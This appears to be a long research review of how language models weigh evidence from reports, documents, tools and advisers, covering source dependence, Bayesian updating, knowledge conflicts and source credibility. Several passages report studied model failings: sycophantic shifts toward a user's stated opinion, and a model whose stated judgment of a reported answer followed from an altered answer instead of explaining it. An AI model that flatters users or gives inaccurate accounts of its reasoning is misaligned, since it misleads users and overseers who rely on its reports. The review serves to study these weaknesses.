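Suppose the prior is 0.5, the reports are independent, and each source's earliest report supports 0 while its other two support 1. Four reports support 1 and two support 0, so the correct probability of 1 is 0.775. Because the rule keeps only the earliest report from each source, it gives 0.225 and favors 0 instead of 1.

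The cost shrinks as the correlation rises. The rule always uses two reports, one from each source, so someone who follows it gets an expected Brier score of about 0.178 at every level. Someone who uses all six reports correctly gets the following scores (lower is better):

| Correlation | Using all six reports correctly | Counting each source once | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
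| 0.3 | 0.154 | 0.178 | 0.024 |
| 0.6 | 0.166 | 0.178 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0 |

The rule may improve the answers of a model that weighs the reports badly, but if a model already weighs them correctly, the rule makes its answers worse, or leaves them unchanged when the reports are copies. For Haiku, the instruction increased the squared distance by 0.030 when the reports were independent and reduced it by 0.030 when they were copies. Haiku's answers followed the rule closely in both cases, so the effect depended on whether the rule was better than what Haiku did unaided.

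Luna improved by 0.014 with independent reports, although it matched the rule in only one of the 415 worlds where the rule's answer differed from the prior. It repeated the prior less often than before, so the instruction may have helped mainly by getting it to use the reports at all. Ranking the models only by how well they obeyed the instruction would put Opus and Sol highest and Luna last, the reverse of the order in which they benefited.

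Two older open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, overcounted more than Haiku when the reports were copies. Under a prompt that told them not to show any reasoning, Qwen treated three copies as 3.4 independent reports and Gemma treated them as 5.5. The instruction helped both models in this case, by 0.078 for Qwen and 0.043 for Gemma.

Shao and colleagues also tried two milder changes to the prompt. One grouped the reports under a heading for each source, which made little difference on average. The second registered test compared the effect of grouping on copies with its effect on independent reports and detected no difference in how much it helped. The other change added a note explaining that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may still add something, and that the model should neither overcount nor undercount them. This note did not worsen any model's answers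 by more than 0.0002 at any level, but it did little for the models that needed help. For Haiku with copies, it reduced the squared distance by 0.003, a tenth of the reduction from the count-once instruction.

A rule that takes the majority of each source's three reports and counts it as one report loses 0.019 when the reports are independent, compared with 0.045 for the previous rule. Both rules are exact when the reports are copies. Shao and colleagues calculated this without asking any model. Another advantage of a world with known probabilities is that an experimenter can calculate how much a rule loses before testing whether models follow it.

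*Copies or Sources?* (Gao and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar side effect. As Shao and colleagues describe the study, a language model has to combine reports based on sensors whose errors are independent. The exact posterior gives a copy no weight. The study also includes summaries written by models, for which it has no exact posterior. Statements about where the reports came from could also weaken the effect of distinct documents, by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, or one to three percentage points from even odds. The effect is small but in the same direction as the harm to Opus and Sol, since advice meant for copies also reduced the weight of evidence that was not copied.

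### Combining two noisy estimates

When the evidence consists of numerical estimates, the calculation uses their variance, which measures how widely they scatter. The best weighted average of two unbiased, independent estimates gives each a weight proportional to 1 divided by its variance. For one estimate from text and one from an image, the weight of the text is

(1 / text variance) / (1 / text variance + 1 / image variance)

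If the image estimates have twice the standard deviation of the text estimates, their variance is four times as large, so the text should get 80% of the weight. Psychologists have found that people combine sight and touch in roughly this way.

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) applied the same test to nine models. The models had to locate a marker on a line, estimate the ratio of two line lengths, and estimate the distance between the ends of a winding path. They received each problem as text, as an image or as both. A model's errors on text alone and on images alone determined how it ought to combine the two.

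GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, was nearly perfect on the path problem when it had only the text. Its estimates from the image alone were much worse, so it should have almost ignored the image when it had both, but it gave the image too much weight. Its high accuracy on text did not ensure that it weighted the two inputs well. Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, did better than the formula, which is possible because the formula gives the best weighted average and a model can combine inputs in other ways.

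Ma and colleagues also fitted observer models from psychology, simple equations that describe how someone turns what they see into an estimate. In one, each answer is a straight-line function of the true value. In another, it is a weighted average of the current input and a fixed prior expectation, with more weight on whichever is more precise. A third updates the expectation after every trial. In some tests the second model fitted best, with answers pulled towards the middle of the range, as people's often are.

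A good fit is weak evidence, because a fixed habit of giving middling answers would look much the same. Ma and colleagues also changed the conditions and checked whether the weights moved in the right direction. Blurring an image, for example, should make a Bayesian rely more on prior expectations. Each of 15 such tests could add one point to a model's score or subtract one. More accurate models generally scored higher. But the score counts only the direction of a shift, so a tiny shift gets the same point as one of the right size. One manipulation also included an instruction to "behave like a Bayesian observer", so that part of the score partly measures how well the model follows instructions.

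In another manipulation, closer to biased evidence, the experimenters told the models what range the previous values had fallen in. When they deliberately gave a misleading range, errors generally increased because the models shifted their estimates towards it. It is reasonable to shift towards a range one believes, so the result shows how strongly such a statement can influence a model, but not that the model weighed it wrongly.

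### Checking a model against its own probabilities

Many questions have no known reliabilities. A researcher can still ask whether a model's probabilities fit together. Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance that a negotiation will end in agreement. It also estimates that one side would make an early concession in 60% of negotiations that succeed and 30% of those that fail. After learning of such a concession, it should raise its estimate to

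(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.57

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with the user. Its tasks included forecasting how conversations would end and judging whether actions were moral. A user's opinion can be real evidence, so moving towards it isn't necessarily a mistake. The study therefore compared three prompts: one with no opinion, one that attributed an opinion to an unnamed third party, and one that attributed the same opinion to the user. The difference between a model's answers to the last two isolates the effect of attributing the opinion to the user.

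The models shifted their answers further for users. This significantly increased the error in most models that already reacted too strongly to evidence. In models that reacted too weakly, the extra shift could bring the answer closer to the calculated one by accident.

Consistency is a weaker standard than correctness. If the model in the negotiation example were badly wrong about how often concessions lead to agreement, 0.57 would still be the consistent answer but a poor forecast.

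Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, made a similar comparison using token probabilities. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." The experimenters measured the probability the model assigned to this sentence after each author's name. The ratio of the two probabilities determines how far the sentence should shift the odds between the two writers. Their score is the correlation between the expected and actual changes in log-odds over 6,460 such comparisons.

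The score rose with model size, from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with nearly 15 billion. Across all the models, the score's correlation with the logarithm of size was 0.906. An earlier study found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but Imran and colleagues suspect that its measure, which was based on the size of errors, penalised models that make more confident predictions.

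A correlation ignores the size of the updates, so a model that always updated half as much as it should would get a perfect score. Every model in the study updated too little. For the Qwen model, the actual change was on average 48% of the expected change, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by four multiplied them by about two. Imran and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they suggest that it is related to their evidence sentences being much less probable than the options being compared, such as authors' names. They tested only models that had completed the initial training on text, without the further training that turns them into chatbots.

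Updating too little differs from the error Kawada and Kellis measured on arithmetic problems, where models gave too little weight to their own earlier view. A model can make both errors at once.

### Updating over many rounds

Most of these experiments present the evidence all at once. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) followed models as evidence accumulated. In one of its games, the model and an opponent each choose action A or B in every round. The opponent is one of two types, which differ in how often they choose A, and the prompt describes both. If one type chooses A 80% of the time and the other 40%, each A doubles the odds that the opponent is the first type. The opponent never changes its strategy, so an A in round 10 is as informative as an A in round 1.

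The researchers asked the models which type they were facing and trained simple statistical classifiers to read the answer from the models' internal activity. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 20B, using the same correlation score as Imran and colleagues. In the early rounds, the estimates read from internal activity followed Bayes' theorem much better than the models' stated estimates, but both got worse as the game went on. By round 10, the score for the internal estimates was below half its initial value. In a poker game and in a game of finding the player who does not know a secret word, it fell that far in only three turns.

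In the game with two actions, Llama's internal estimates also moved by about the right amount at first but by too little later. The prompt contained the full history each time, so the model still had access to earlier rounds, but the opponent's first and most recent actions were easier to read from Llama's internal activity than those in between. If other models behave in the same way, an agent that receives a correction late in a long task may underreact to it, even if it would have handled the same correction well at the start. However, the tests covered games with short prompts, and a classifier's estimate is only indirect evidence of what a model uses.

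Weighing evidence well did not guarantee a good decision either. In the game with two actions, the model would have earned more in about 95% of games if it had chosen the best response to the estimate in its own internal activity. A researcher who recorded only the final choice would mistake this for a failure to understand the evidence.

### From disclosed probabilities to real documents

Real documents do not state their reliability or how they depend on each other, so a model reading the news would have to guess the number that Shao and colleagues put in the prompt. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* suggests that dependence can be hard to detect. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles, a program that looked for similar text linked 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many of the articles' counterparts were not in the sample. In a test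 with known copies, the program found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 versions that language models had reworded.

In another exploratory run, Shao and colleagues told the models that each report was right 65% of the time, but described the dependence between reports only in words, as one of four levels, without the numbers. Opus came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in 319 of 998 worlds and Sol in 435, whereas both did so in all 998 when they had the numbers. Their answers were still sensible. At a correlation of 0.3, Opus treated three agreeing reports as worth 1.86 independent ones instead of 1.70. These gaps may not be errors, because the exact posterior uses numbers that the models did not have.

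Experiments with an abstract state of 0 or 1 also cannot measure how much a model's own beliefs would distort its weighing of evidence, because the model has no leaning about an invented state beyond the prior in the prompt. Such leanings matter with real questions. Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted a source's mistake more often when it matched an answer they already considered plausible.

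## Evidence that contradicts what the model already believes

A model usually has an answer to a question about the real world before it reads any documents. To study how it responds to contradicting evidence, researchers record that answer, give the model a text or tool result that supports a different one, and see which answer it then chooses.

### Creating the contradiction

Xie and colleagues first asked each model a question without giving it any documents, such as who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is, and had it explain its answer ("Demis Hassabis"). They then replaced the answer with another of the same kind ("Jeff Dean") and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting the new answer. A separate program checked that each text supported its answer. They also gave the model its own explanation as a document and dropped the question if the model's answer changed. On one of their two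 question sets, the answer changed in 2% to 17% of cases, depending on the model.

The last step limits the test to answers the model holds firmly, but a firm answer can still be wrong. Without documents, GPT-4 got 49% of the questions in the same set wrong. One model named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage that contradicted it named the right one. The overall rate at which models switch answers therefore includes both cases where the passage corrected the model and cases where it misled the model.

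### From swapped names to convincing passages

Early studies, including one by Longpre and colleagues in 2021, used entity substitution, which takes a passage that supports the model's answer and replaces every mention of that answer with another name of the same type. Models tended to keep the answer they had learned. But the edited passages often made little sense. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the text called London the capital of the USA and then mentioned the Washington Monument.

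In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) found that question-answering models relied mostly on retrieved passages in the settings where they performed best. Contradictions among the passages hardly changed the models' confidence.

Xie and colleagues then tested edited and newly written passages on the same models. The models often kept their answers when given the edited passages, but when given two coherent passages against their answer and none for it, ChatGPT kept its answer in only 3.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.9%. Much of the earlier resistance was probably due to badly written evidence.

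When the models also received a passage that agreed with them, they kept their answers far more often, which Xie and colleagues called confirmation bias. Bayesian updating would produce some of this effect. If the two passages are equally convincing, they cancel out and leave the earlier belief unchanged, so a model with a firm answer should nearly always keep it. ChatGPT kept its answer in only 43% of cases. The results with one supporting passage and two contradicting ones are better evidence of bias. The net evidence is then the same as with a single contradicting passage, which usually changed the answer, yet GPT-4 kept its answer in half of these cases. This could also occur without bias, because a reader who suspected that the same author wrote both contradicting passages would give the second less weight.

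*ClashEval* (2024) examined cases where a document contradicted a model's correct answer. Liu and Gao (2026) report in *Trusting the Tool* that models adopted the wrong content in more than 60% of these cases, though less often when the error was more implausible.

More recent models have the same weakness. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on common-sense and mathematics questions. A user or a document asserted either the right answer or a wrong one. Li and colleagues call most of the models "impressionable". On average, models whose own answer was wrong adopted a correct assertion 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the question set and the type of source, but models whose own answer was right resisted a wrong assertion only 31% to 41% of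 the time.

These assertions were short and came without evidence or a track record, so a model had little besides its own confidence to tell right ones from wrong ones. If assertions in real use are usually right, following most of them could be a good policy. The results show that the models do not separate right assertions from wrong ones well, but not how much weight a model should give an assertion in general.

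### An equation for the final odds

Kawada and Kellis, whose log-odds equation appeared earlier, ran more than ten million trials on twelve models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. The trials covered eight domains: arithmetic, word problems, systems of equations, logic, physics, molecular sequences, quantum systems and genetics.

One of their examples is 4 × 28 + 15. The correct answer is 127, but a calculator reports 137. Before the model sees the report, the experimenters measure the probability it assigns to each candidate answer. They measure the probabilities again with the report in the prompt. For this example, their equation is

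log [p(137) / p(127)] = w × log [q(137) / q(127)] + s

where q is a probability before the report and p is one after it. The term s is the push that the report gives to 137 relative to 127. As before, w is the weight that the model leaves on its earlier odds, and it is 1 for a Bayesian. To estimate w, Kawada and Kellis showed a model different wrong values for the same problem and measured how closely the final log-odds followed the earlier ones.

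Suppose a report multiplies the odds on a value by 20. Before the report, the model gave 137 half the probability of 127, and 138 one thousandth the probability of 127.

| Reported value | Odds against 127 before the report | Odds after it, w = 1 | Odds after it, w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 1 to 2 | 10 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| 138 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 50 | 1.3 to 1 |

The answer to 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, because 4 × 28 ends in 2 and 15 ends in 5. A Bayesian who used this fact would accept 137 but reject 138, while a model with a weight of 0.4 would accept both. A low weight is most harmful in cases like 138, where the model had a good reason to rule out the reported value.

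The earlier arithmetic range of 0.20 to 0.65 combines reports from users and from tools. When a user stated the value, w was between 0.30 and 0.85. When a tool returned the value, w was between 0.00 and 0.44, and in all nine models it was lower than when a user stated the value. Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, gave its earlier odds no weight after a tool result but a weight of 0.60 after a user's statement. Outside arithmetic, Kawada and Kellis measured weights from 0.13 to 0.69.

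A weight below 1 isn't always a mistake. The Bayesian benchmark uses the model's earlier probabilities without correcting them, and these were often poor. On 77% to 96% of the eligible arithmetic problems, depending on the model, the model's most common wrong answer started out more probable than the correct one. Discounting such unreliable odds could make a model more accurate.

The equation also predicts the effect of several messages in a row. Each message acts on the odds left by the previous one, so with w = 0.5, two messages reduce the weight of the original view to a quarter. A second message that agrees with the first should add less than the first did, and later messages should count for more than earlier ones. Kawada and Kellis found both effects, though not always of the predicted size. When the second message repeated the first exactly, most models gave it much less weight than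 the equation predicts.

### Why a model's own mistakes persuade it

To find each model's most common mistake on a problem, Kawada and Kellis sampled its answers many times without any report. They then compared reports of this mistake with reports of other wrong values that were equally far from the correct answer and had the same relation to its last digit.

All nine models accepted their own mistake more often than the other values. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own mistake 65% of the time and the other values 6% of the time. The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted theirs 99% of the time and the other values about 65% of the time. Persuasion doesn't explain all of the difference, because a model that often answers 137 unaided would sometimes have given that answer without the report. But even among wrong values that a model had never given in its sampled answers, it more often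 accepted reports of those to which it had assigned a higher probability.

A Bayesian would also accept 137 more readily than 138, as the table shows. What a Bayesian would add is an allowance for the kinds of mistakes the source makes. If a calculator is right with probability r, and a fraction f of its errors on this problem are 137, a report of 137 multiplies the odds on 137 against 127 by

r / [(1 − r) × f]

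With r = 0.9 and errors spread evenly over 100 values, the factor is 900. If half of the errors are 137, the factor is only 18, so the report is much weaker evidence when the source tends to make this mistake. This matters most when the source is another language model, which may well make the same mistakes as the one reading its answer. A test that replaces correct tool results with random numbers would not reveal this problem.

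Whether a wrong report lowers accuracy also depends on how well the model can solve the problem on its own. On problems that models almost never solved unaided, a wrong value close to the truth raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because it narrowed the range of plausible answers. It lowered accuracy from 100% to 41% on problems that they always solved unaided. So no fixed rule for how much to trust a source can be best for every question.

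### Rejecting an answer and then using it

A model could avoid being misled by checking the reported answer. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic problems that require setting each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked just by going through the conditions. In one trial, they asked the model whether a proposed solution was valid, and in a separate trial, they gave it the same proposal and asked it to solve the problem.

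When the models could write out their work, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the invalid proposals, and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73%. Yet in the other trial, they adopted 93% to 100% of the proposals they had rejected. Qwen3 32B, which had rejected all the invalid proposals, adopted all of them in that trial.

The rejection rates alone do not prove that the models could check, because every proposal in that test was invalid and a model that always answered "invalid" would have scored 100%. But in a test with both valid and invalid conditions, where guessing gives 50%, eleven models scored between 67% and 100%. When they solved the problem, then, the models did not run, or did not act on, a check that most of them could perform. This doesn't show that they knowingly used an answer they had just rejected, because they could not see their earlier verdict.

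The models may often not have tried to work out the answers. On physics and molecular-sequence tasks, ten of the twelve models typically wrote no more than 33 tokens of working, although they had room for 4,096. Gemma 4 31B wrote more. It adopted wrong answers in 93% of trials when the prompt asked for a short answer, compared with 45% of the trials where it wrote the least working and 21% of those where it wrote the most.

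*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found a similar gap with research evidence. Models identified fabricated statistics 76% to 100% of the time when they examined the methodology in isolation. But when they combined several sources into an estimate, they gave similar numbers whether the statistics were fabricated or valid.

### Following the report through the network

Kawada and Kellis also looked for the point at which a reported answer takes effect inside a model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and they copied the internal state from one run into another to see how the answer changed. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, changing the state at the position of the reported number affected the answer more than changing it at the position where the model was about to write its answer. In the late layers, the reverse was true. The two effects were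 equal about 79% of the way through the layers in Llama and 81% of the way through in Qwen3 8B.

A second experiment tested why some models use the last-digit check and others do not. A simple classifier could tell from a model's internal state whether a reported value had the right last digit, with 84% accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B and 75% for Gemma 4 E4B. When the experimenters artificially shifted this signal, Gemma's acceptance of reported values rose from 37% to 53% over the range they tried, but Llama's hardly changed. Llama did not use the information, although its internal state carried it at least as clearly as Gemma's.

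A model's stated judgment of a reported answer may also be a poor guide to why it used that answer. Before answering 60 problems, Llama called the reported value correct on 58. The experimenters then altered its internal state so that its answer changed on every problem. When asked again afterwards, it called the reported value incorrect on all 60, so in this case its judgment followed from its answer.

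### Advice and change of mind

When a model receives advice from another model, experimenters can state how reliable the adviser is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was a city's latitude. A second prompt then presented advice from another model, with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%. The adviser was fictional, so the experimenters could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. In half of the conditions, they also hid Gemma's own first answer by replacing it with "xx".

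Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when it could not see its first answer and in 13.1% when it could. Seeing that answer also raised its confidence by 21 percentage points, even though its own answer was not new evidence. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Simple copying can't explain the effect. On an easy question about which number was even, the experimenters replaced Gemma's correct answer with a wrong one, and Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time.

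When its first answer was hidden, Gemma overreacted to disagreement. Its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' theorem required when the advice contradicted its answer, but only 1.095 times as far when the advice agreed. Even when the prompt listed the adviser's accuracy as 50%, which makes the advice worthless, Gemma changed its answer after disagreement more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 77%. Some of these changes were random because the experimenters sampled the answers, but Gemma changed its answer less often when the adviser gave none.

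Kawada and Kellis's equation can explain part of this. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. A Bayesian's confidence would fall to 63%. If the model gives its earlier odds a weight of only 0.5, its confidence falls to 46% and it changes its answer. But when the adviser agrees, the same low weight would raise the model's confidence to only 82%, compared with a Bayesian's 90%. Gemma did not underreact to agreement in this way, so it seems to have given extra weight to disagreement specifically.

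Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, also tended to keep their first answer when it was visible. So in a long conversation, whether a model accepts a correction may depend partly on whether its earlier answer is still in the context.

### Claims that a model could check

Liu and Gao studied deference when models could always check the claims they were given. They asked models to decide whether C or C++ functions contained a security flaw, and added notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Each function came in a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Some notes were true. Others gave a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, or a false alarm that an existing check was missing, and the model could tell from the code that these were wrong.

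DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 64% of real flaws when given false assurances, compared with 75% when given true notes about the same operations. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired code from 67% to 79%, apparently because they led the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it then found. In its answers, the model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

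Liu and Gao then registered a prediction that the same asymmetry would appear in seven models they had not yet tried, and on average it did. False assurances significantly reduced the detection of flaws in four of the seven, including a fall of 19 percentage points each in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models released in 2026. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations tested. Kimi K2.6 was an exception to the asymmetry because it called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes.

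False assurances might just be harder to refute, since this requires showing that a check is absent instead of finding one that is present. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The difference was larger in the share of functions for which it refuted every false claim, which was 36 of 57 with assurances and 48 of 57 with alarms. So difficulty explains some of the asymmetry, but most of it seems to come from which claims the model checks. As with the logic problems, the model did not always check claims that it was able to check.

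### Source authority and evidence quality

A contradicting text can persuade a model through its source or the evidence it cites. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied the two separately. They asked four models to rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then presented a counterargument. They used four levels of source, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and four levels of evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. Even when the evidence was weak, more authoritative sources produced larger shifts in agreement.

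To compare models, Qi and Lerman divided each shift by the product of the two levels. A one-point shift scores 1 for a Reddit user with a pilot study and 1/16 for the World Health Organization with a large trial. A high average means weak sources and weak evidence can move the model. On clearly false claims, average scores ranged from 0.02 for Qwen3.5 9B to 0.26 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qi and Lerman describe these scores as near zero, but a model that moved by one point in all 16 conditions would average 0.27, so the description fits Qwen much better than Llama.

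Models changed their level of agreement more on claims that exaggerated a real effect or stated a reasonable point too absolutely. This isn't necessarily gullibility, since a model that strongly agrees with an overly absolute claim should become more moderate when given a good counterexample.

Li and colleagues compared how much users and documents influence language models. Documents had more influence in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. Among Llama models, this preference appeared only after the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, users had slightly more influence.

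### Do larger models yield more or less?

The studies appear to disagree about the effect of model size. Some find that larger models are more likely to keep their own answers, while others find no difference or the reverse. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same family. Higher numbers mean that the model relied more on its own view.

| Study and condition | Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
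|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, coherent passages, Llama 2 | Answers kept | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Li and colleagues, common sense, Llama 3 before assistant training | Share of influence from own knowledge | 52% | 38% |
| Li and colleagues, common sense, Llama 3 after it | Same | 39% | 53% |
| Li and colleagues, mathematics, Llama 3 before it | Same | 7% | 11% |
| Li and colleagues, mathematics, Llama 3 after it | Same | 21% | 47% |
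| Kawada and Kellis, arithmetic, user's statement, Llama 3.1 | Weight on earlier odds | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Kawada and Kellis, arithmetic, tool result, Llama 3.1 | Same | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Kawada and Kellis, logic problems, Llama 3.1 | Rejected proposals not adopted | 4% | 0% |

The quality of the contradicting text explains one disagreement about model size. Xie and colleagues found that, with entity substitution, larger models in two families kept their answers more often than smaller ones. With coherent passages, this gap nearly vanished for Llama 2. The larger models may just have been better at detecting that the edited text made no sense.

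Assistant training can also reverse the effect of model size. On common-sense questions, the larger Llama 3 model relied less on its own knowledge than the smaller one before assistant training and more after it. Studies that tested only one version would therefore reach opposite conclusions about size, depending on which version they used. On mathematics questions, the larger model relied more on its own knowledge both before and after training, so the reversal also depends on the task.

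Qi and Lerman found that Llama 3.3 70B was the easiest of their four models to persuade and that the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B was among the hardest. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the models come from different families. Each model also wrote the counterargument to its own position, so a more capable model may have faced a better argument.

Among models with assistant training, most comparisons within a family suggest that larger models yield less on questions they can answer. One reason is that they have more knowledge and start with stronger prior odds. Kawada and Kellis found that a model resisted wrong reports more on problems it was good at, and that 28% to 56% of this effect disappeared once they accounted for the probability the model had assigned to the reported value. On the logic problems, however, both sizes of Llama 3.1 adopted almost every invalid proposal,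 despite the larger model's advantage elsewhere.

Model size alone cannot explain the remaining differences. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters, but on word problems the older model adopted the reported answer in 34,564 trials and the newer one in 25,322, out of about 77,000. Kawada and Kellis found that the particular combination of model and domain accounted for 49% to 80% of the variation in how models used evidence.

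## Invented facts with labelled and repeated sources

When a model already has an answer, its response to a new report depends partly on its confidence in that answer. Researchers can remove this influence by asking about people, products and events that do not exist. The reports are then the model's only information about the subject, so a change in its choice must come from the reports or from how the prompt presents them.

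*Copies Are Not Confirmations* backed false claims with three identical news reports. phi4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, accepted 24% of the claims that contradicted well-known facts and 90% of those about invented people. Without any reports, it accepted 7% of the former and at most 1% of the latter.

An invented detail can still be implausible, so researchers test their materials first. Schuster and colleagues removed implausible values, such as a child being married, then showed models pairs of tables without source labels. The models chose the altered value 48.7% to 53.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if both values seemed equally plausible. Ross, Koopman and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, confirmed that small models given no documents could answer only 1% to 3% of the study's questions about fictional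 events.

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) asked about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, but labelled their documents with real outlets such as Britannica, Reddit and 4chan, and had a model imitate each outlet's style. Their results therefore combine the effect of what a model has learned about an outlet with the effect of the writing style. Schuster and colleagues also invented the outlets, so a model can infer little from a label beyond the type of source.

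### Which sources models prefer

Schuster and colleagues started with 373 fictional people, organisations, buildings and other entities, each described in a table. They created 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables by changing one value at a time, such as a birth date by up to a year or a building's capacity by up to 20%. They then labelled the tables with four types of source: government agencies, newspapers, social media users and named individuals.

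They tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model every pair in both orders, with and without labels.

Overall, the models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals, with little difference between named people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. No model's preferences were circular. For example, a model that preferred government agencies to newspapers and newspapers to individuals also preferred government agencies to individuals. The overall ranking stayed the same when the experimenters reworded the instructions or replaced the answer letters with numbers.

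All the models also preferred a table with any of these sources to one labelled "No source available". But the label itself may count against a table. When the experimenters removed it and the mention of sources in the instructions, most models still preferred tables attributed to institutions to tables with no source label, but less strongly. Naming an individual made some models more likely to choose a table and others less likely.

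Models also favoured more popular sources, preferring newspapers with a circulation of at least 25,000 to those with at most 5,000, and social media users with at least 1,000 followers to those with fewer than 100. To test whether the models simply preferred larger numbers, Schuster and colleagues kept the newspapers' numbers but replaced the word "circulation" with "Article ID". The preference disappeared, so the models were responding to what the number meant.

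Personal characteristics had weaker effects. Most models slightly favoured people with academic titles, older people and women, although studies have found that human readers consider men more credible.

A sensible reader might well rank sources similarly for a date of birth, but the averages also cover attributes such as marital status, on which a relative could be better informed than a newspaper.

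### Asking a model which source it trusts

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly, with questions such as "Who would you rate higher in terms of credibility?", and compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting tables. With 15 pairs of source types or features and 13 models, there were 195 comparisons. In 139, the answers showed the same preference as the choices but significantly more strongly, and in 38 they showed the opposite preference.

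Most reversals came from models that had behaved differently from the rest. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, were the only models to favour information from young people over information from old people, but both named older people as more credible when asked. The models' answers about credibility therefore agreed more than their behaviour did. A researcher who only asked about credibility would overestimate the effect of most labels and miss the unusual cases.

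Ahdritz and Kleiman found a similar gap. In one task, they gave each model a single unreliable document about an invented subject, such as fan fiction that mentioned an agency's budget, along with irrelevant web pages. They instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to admit when they did not know the answer. Every model still repeated the unreliable information more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always, although all could name the better sources when asked.

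The models did much better when a reliable document gave a different answer. They could evidently tell the documents apart, but when given only the unreliable one, they often answered instead of declining. A test that always supplies two conflicting documents would miss this weakness.

### Two users, or one user twice

The experiment described so far gives each side one table. Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against stronger support for the other value from social media, the least preferred type of source. They varied the number of users and the number of tables separately:

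| Support for the social media value | Tables | Users | Average shift from one table and one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above one table | 1 | 2 | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 2 | 1 | 30.0 points |

The shifts are percentage-point changes in source preference. All 13 models preferred social media when there were two tables, whether the tables came from one user or two, but they still preferred the government when two users were named above a single table.

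The clearest mistake is in the last row. A user who posts the same table twice adds no new evidence, so the correct shift is zero. The other two rows have no exact correct shift, because the prompt does not state whether the second user found the date independently. The shift should still be about the same in both, since the same two kinds of user vouch for the same information, but printing the table twice made a difference of nearly 28 points.

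These results suggest that much of the tendency to follow the majority, which earlier studies had found in models, may be a response to repeated text. Adding a second table from the same user moved the models about five times as far as adding a second user to the same table. When the tables were already separate, giving them different users added only about four points. However, the second name in a shared heading is easy to overlook, so the 6.2-point shift from adding it may understate the effect of a second user whom the prompt made more prominent.

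Repetition can have as large an effect as a good independent source. Gemma 3 4B initially favoured the government's answer by 3.4 points, and repetition moved it 33.2 points the other way. If these points are measured from an even split, the probability of the government's answer fell from about 53% to 20%. That divides the odds by about 4.5, roughly the effect of a contrary report from an independent source that is right 82% of the time.

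Repetition also reversed preferences when the repeated table had no source. The effect was strongest when neither side had a source, so the labels still had some influence. Telling the models that simple repetition should not affect their choice weakened the effect but did not remove it in most of them.

### The same words in one record or four

Splitting a text across several records can change its weight as evidence even when no passage is repeated word for word. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) invented 48 pairs of competing products. For one product in each pair, they wrote four short texts in different genres, all restating the same three facts from one marketing campaign. The prompt presented the texts, 160 words in total, either in one record or divided among four. Both versions had the same number of record slots and the same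 total length.

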